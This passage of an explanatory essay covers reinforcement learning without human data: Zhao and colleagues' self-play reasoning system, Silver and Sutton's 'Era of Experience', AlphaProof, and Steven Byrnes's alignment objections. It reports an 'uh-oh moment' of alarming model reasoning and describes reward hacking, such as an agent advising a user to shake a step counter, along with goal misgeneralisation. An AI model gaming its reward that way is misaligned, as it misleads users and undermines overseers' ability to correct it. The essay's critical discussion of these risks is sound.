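With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once, 0.5 for one it gets right four times, and zero for one it always or never gets right. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver can sometimes do, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

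In Go, two copies of a program can share a mistake that never shows up in their games against each other. Here, running the code reveals the right answer even if the model is wrong both as proposer and as solver. But if the solver fails at some kind of task every time, the proposer earns nothing for setting it, so training may steer away from the tasks the model is worst at.

Zhao and colleagues report that their system scored on average 1.8 percentage points higher in mathematics and programming than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. Two of their models improved at mathematics by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they were trained only on programming tasks.

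The results depended heavily on what the models had learned in pretraining. Before this training, a version specialised in code was 3.6 points behind the general version at mathematics, and afterwards it was 0.7 points ahead. Larger models also gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. "Zero data" means no new human problems or solutions, but the method still depends on what the model learned from people earlier.

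The models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their code, as programmers do. But a version built on Meta's Llama 3.1 occasionally produced reasoning that the team found alarming and called an "uh-oh moment". This justifies examining such models carefully, but it is weak evidence that leaving out human-written problems caused the behaviour, because Llama had already learned from human text that contains plenty of alarming ideas.

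### The argument over human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, thinks AI should rely much less on people. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't exceed them in many important areas. They say developers will soon have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, and that human data by definition doesn't include new theorems and inventions.

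Human judgement also limits an agent when people reward its plans before seeing the results, because the agent can't learn a strategy that its judges undervalue. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from measured consequences instead. A health assistant's rewards, for example, might depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and activity. They also expect agents to find more efficient ways of reasoning than human language. They suggest that a system that had learned only from the thinking of 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in religious terms and would have needed experiments to get further.

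Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. It started with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million of its own through reinforcement learning. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), which Silver co-wrote, says AlphaZero inspired its design.

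AlphaProof started with a small amount of human data and built a great deal on it. According to Silver and Sutton, it also proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. People can rely on a checked proof even if they could never have predicted its steps, so this difference matters less in formal mathematics than it would in areas without such a check, such as health advice.

Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Three of the new co-founders worked with Silver on AlphaStar, including Wojciech Czarnecki, the lead author of the spinning-top theory of games. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* (Huang and Lin),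 an announcement by one of the company's investors, describes a planned system with "No pre-training. No imitation." Unlike R1-Zero, such a system would be a true from-scratch agent, but so far it is only an ambition.

Sutton co-founded Oak Lab, a company with a similar aim. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he wants agents to keep learning from their own experience and thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence.

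Silver and Sutton accept that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret. They also say that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. They propose letting people correct the reward over time. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the system would adjust which measurements it rewarded. If an agent began pursuing its goal in a harmful way, the system would respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward before the damage became serious. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

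The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement learning agents, but he denies that anyone knows how to make them safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that the usual cycle of running an agent, noticing bad behaviour and fixing the reward will eventually fail catastrophically.

One reason Byrnes gives in *Foom & Doom 2* is that programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language. A language model asked for healthy habits has learned from human text roughly what that means, but an agent rewarded for a high step count might just tell the user to shake the step counter. Byrnes expects failures of this kind to become common again. He also worries about goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that fits the reward during training but leads to different behaviour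 in new situations.

Training on human text doesn't make a model robust either, since people can still find inputs that cause language models to give responses their developers trained them to avoid.

One reply to Byrnes is that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway, because an agent that cheats on its tasks isn't much use. Commercial pressure will probably remove faults that show up in ordinary work, but KataGo became superhuman while still misjudging rings, and ordinary games gave little sign of the problem. Its developers could spend years correcting the mistake because the only harm was lost games of Go. Silver and Sutton's plan depends on people noticing a fault while it is still easy to fix, which will be harder if they can't follow the agent's reasoning.
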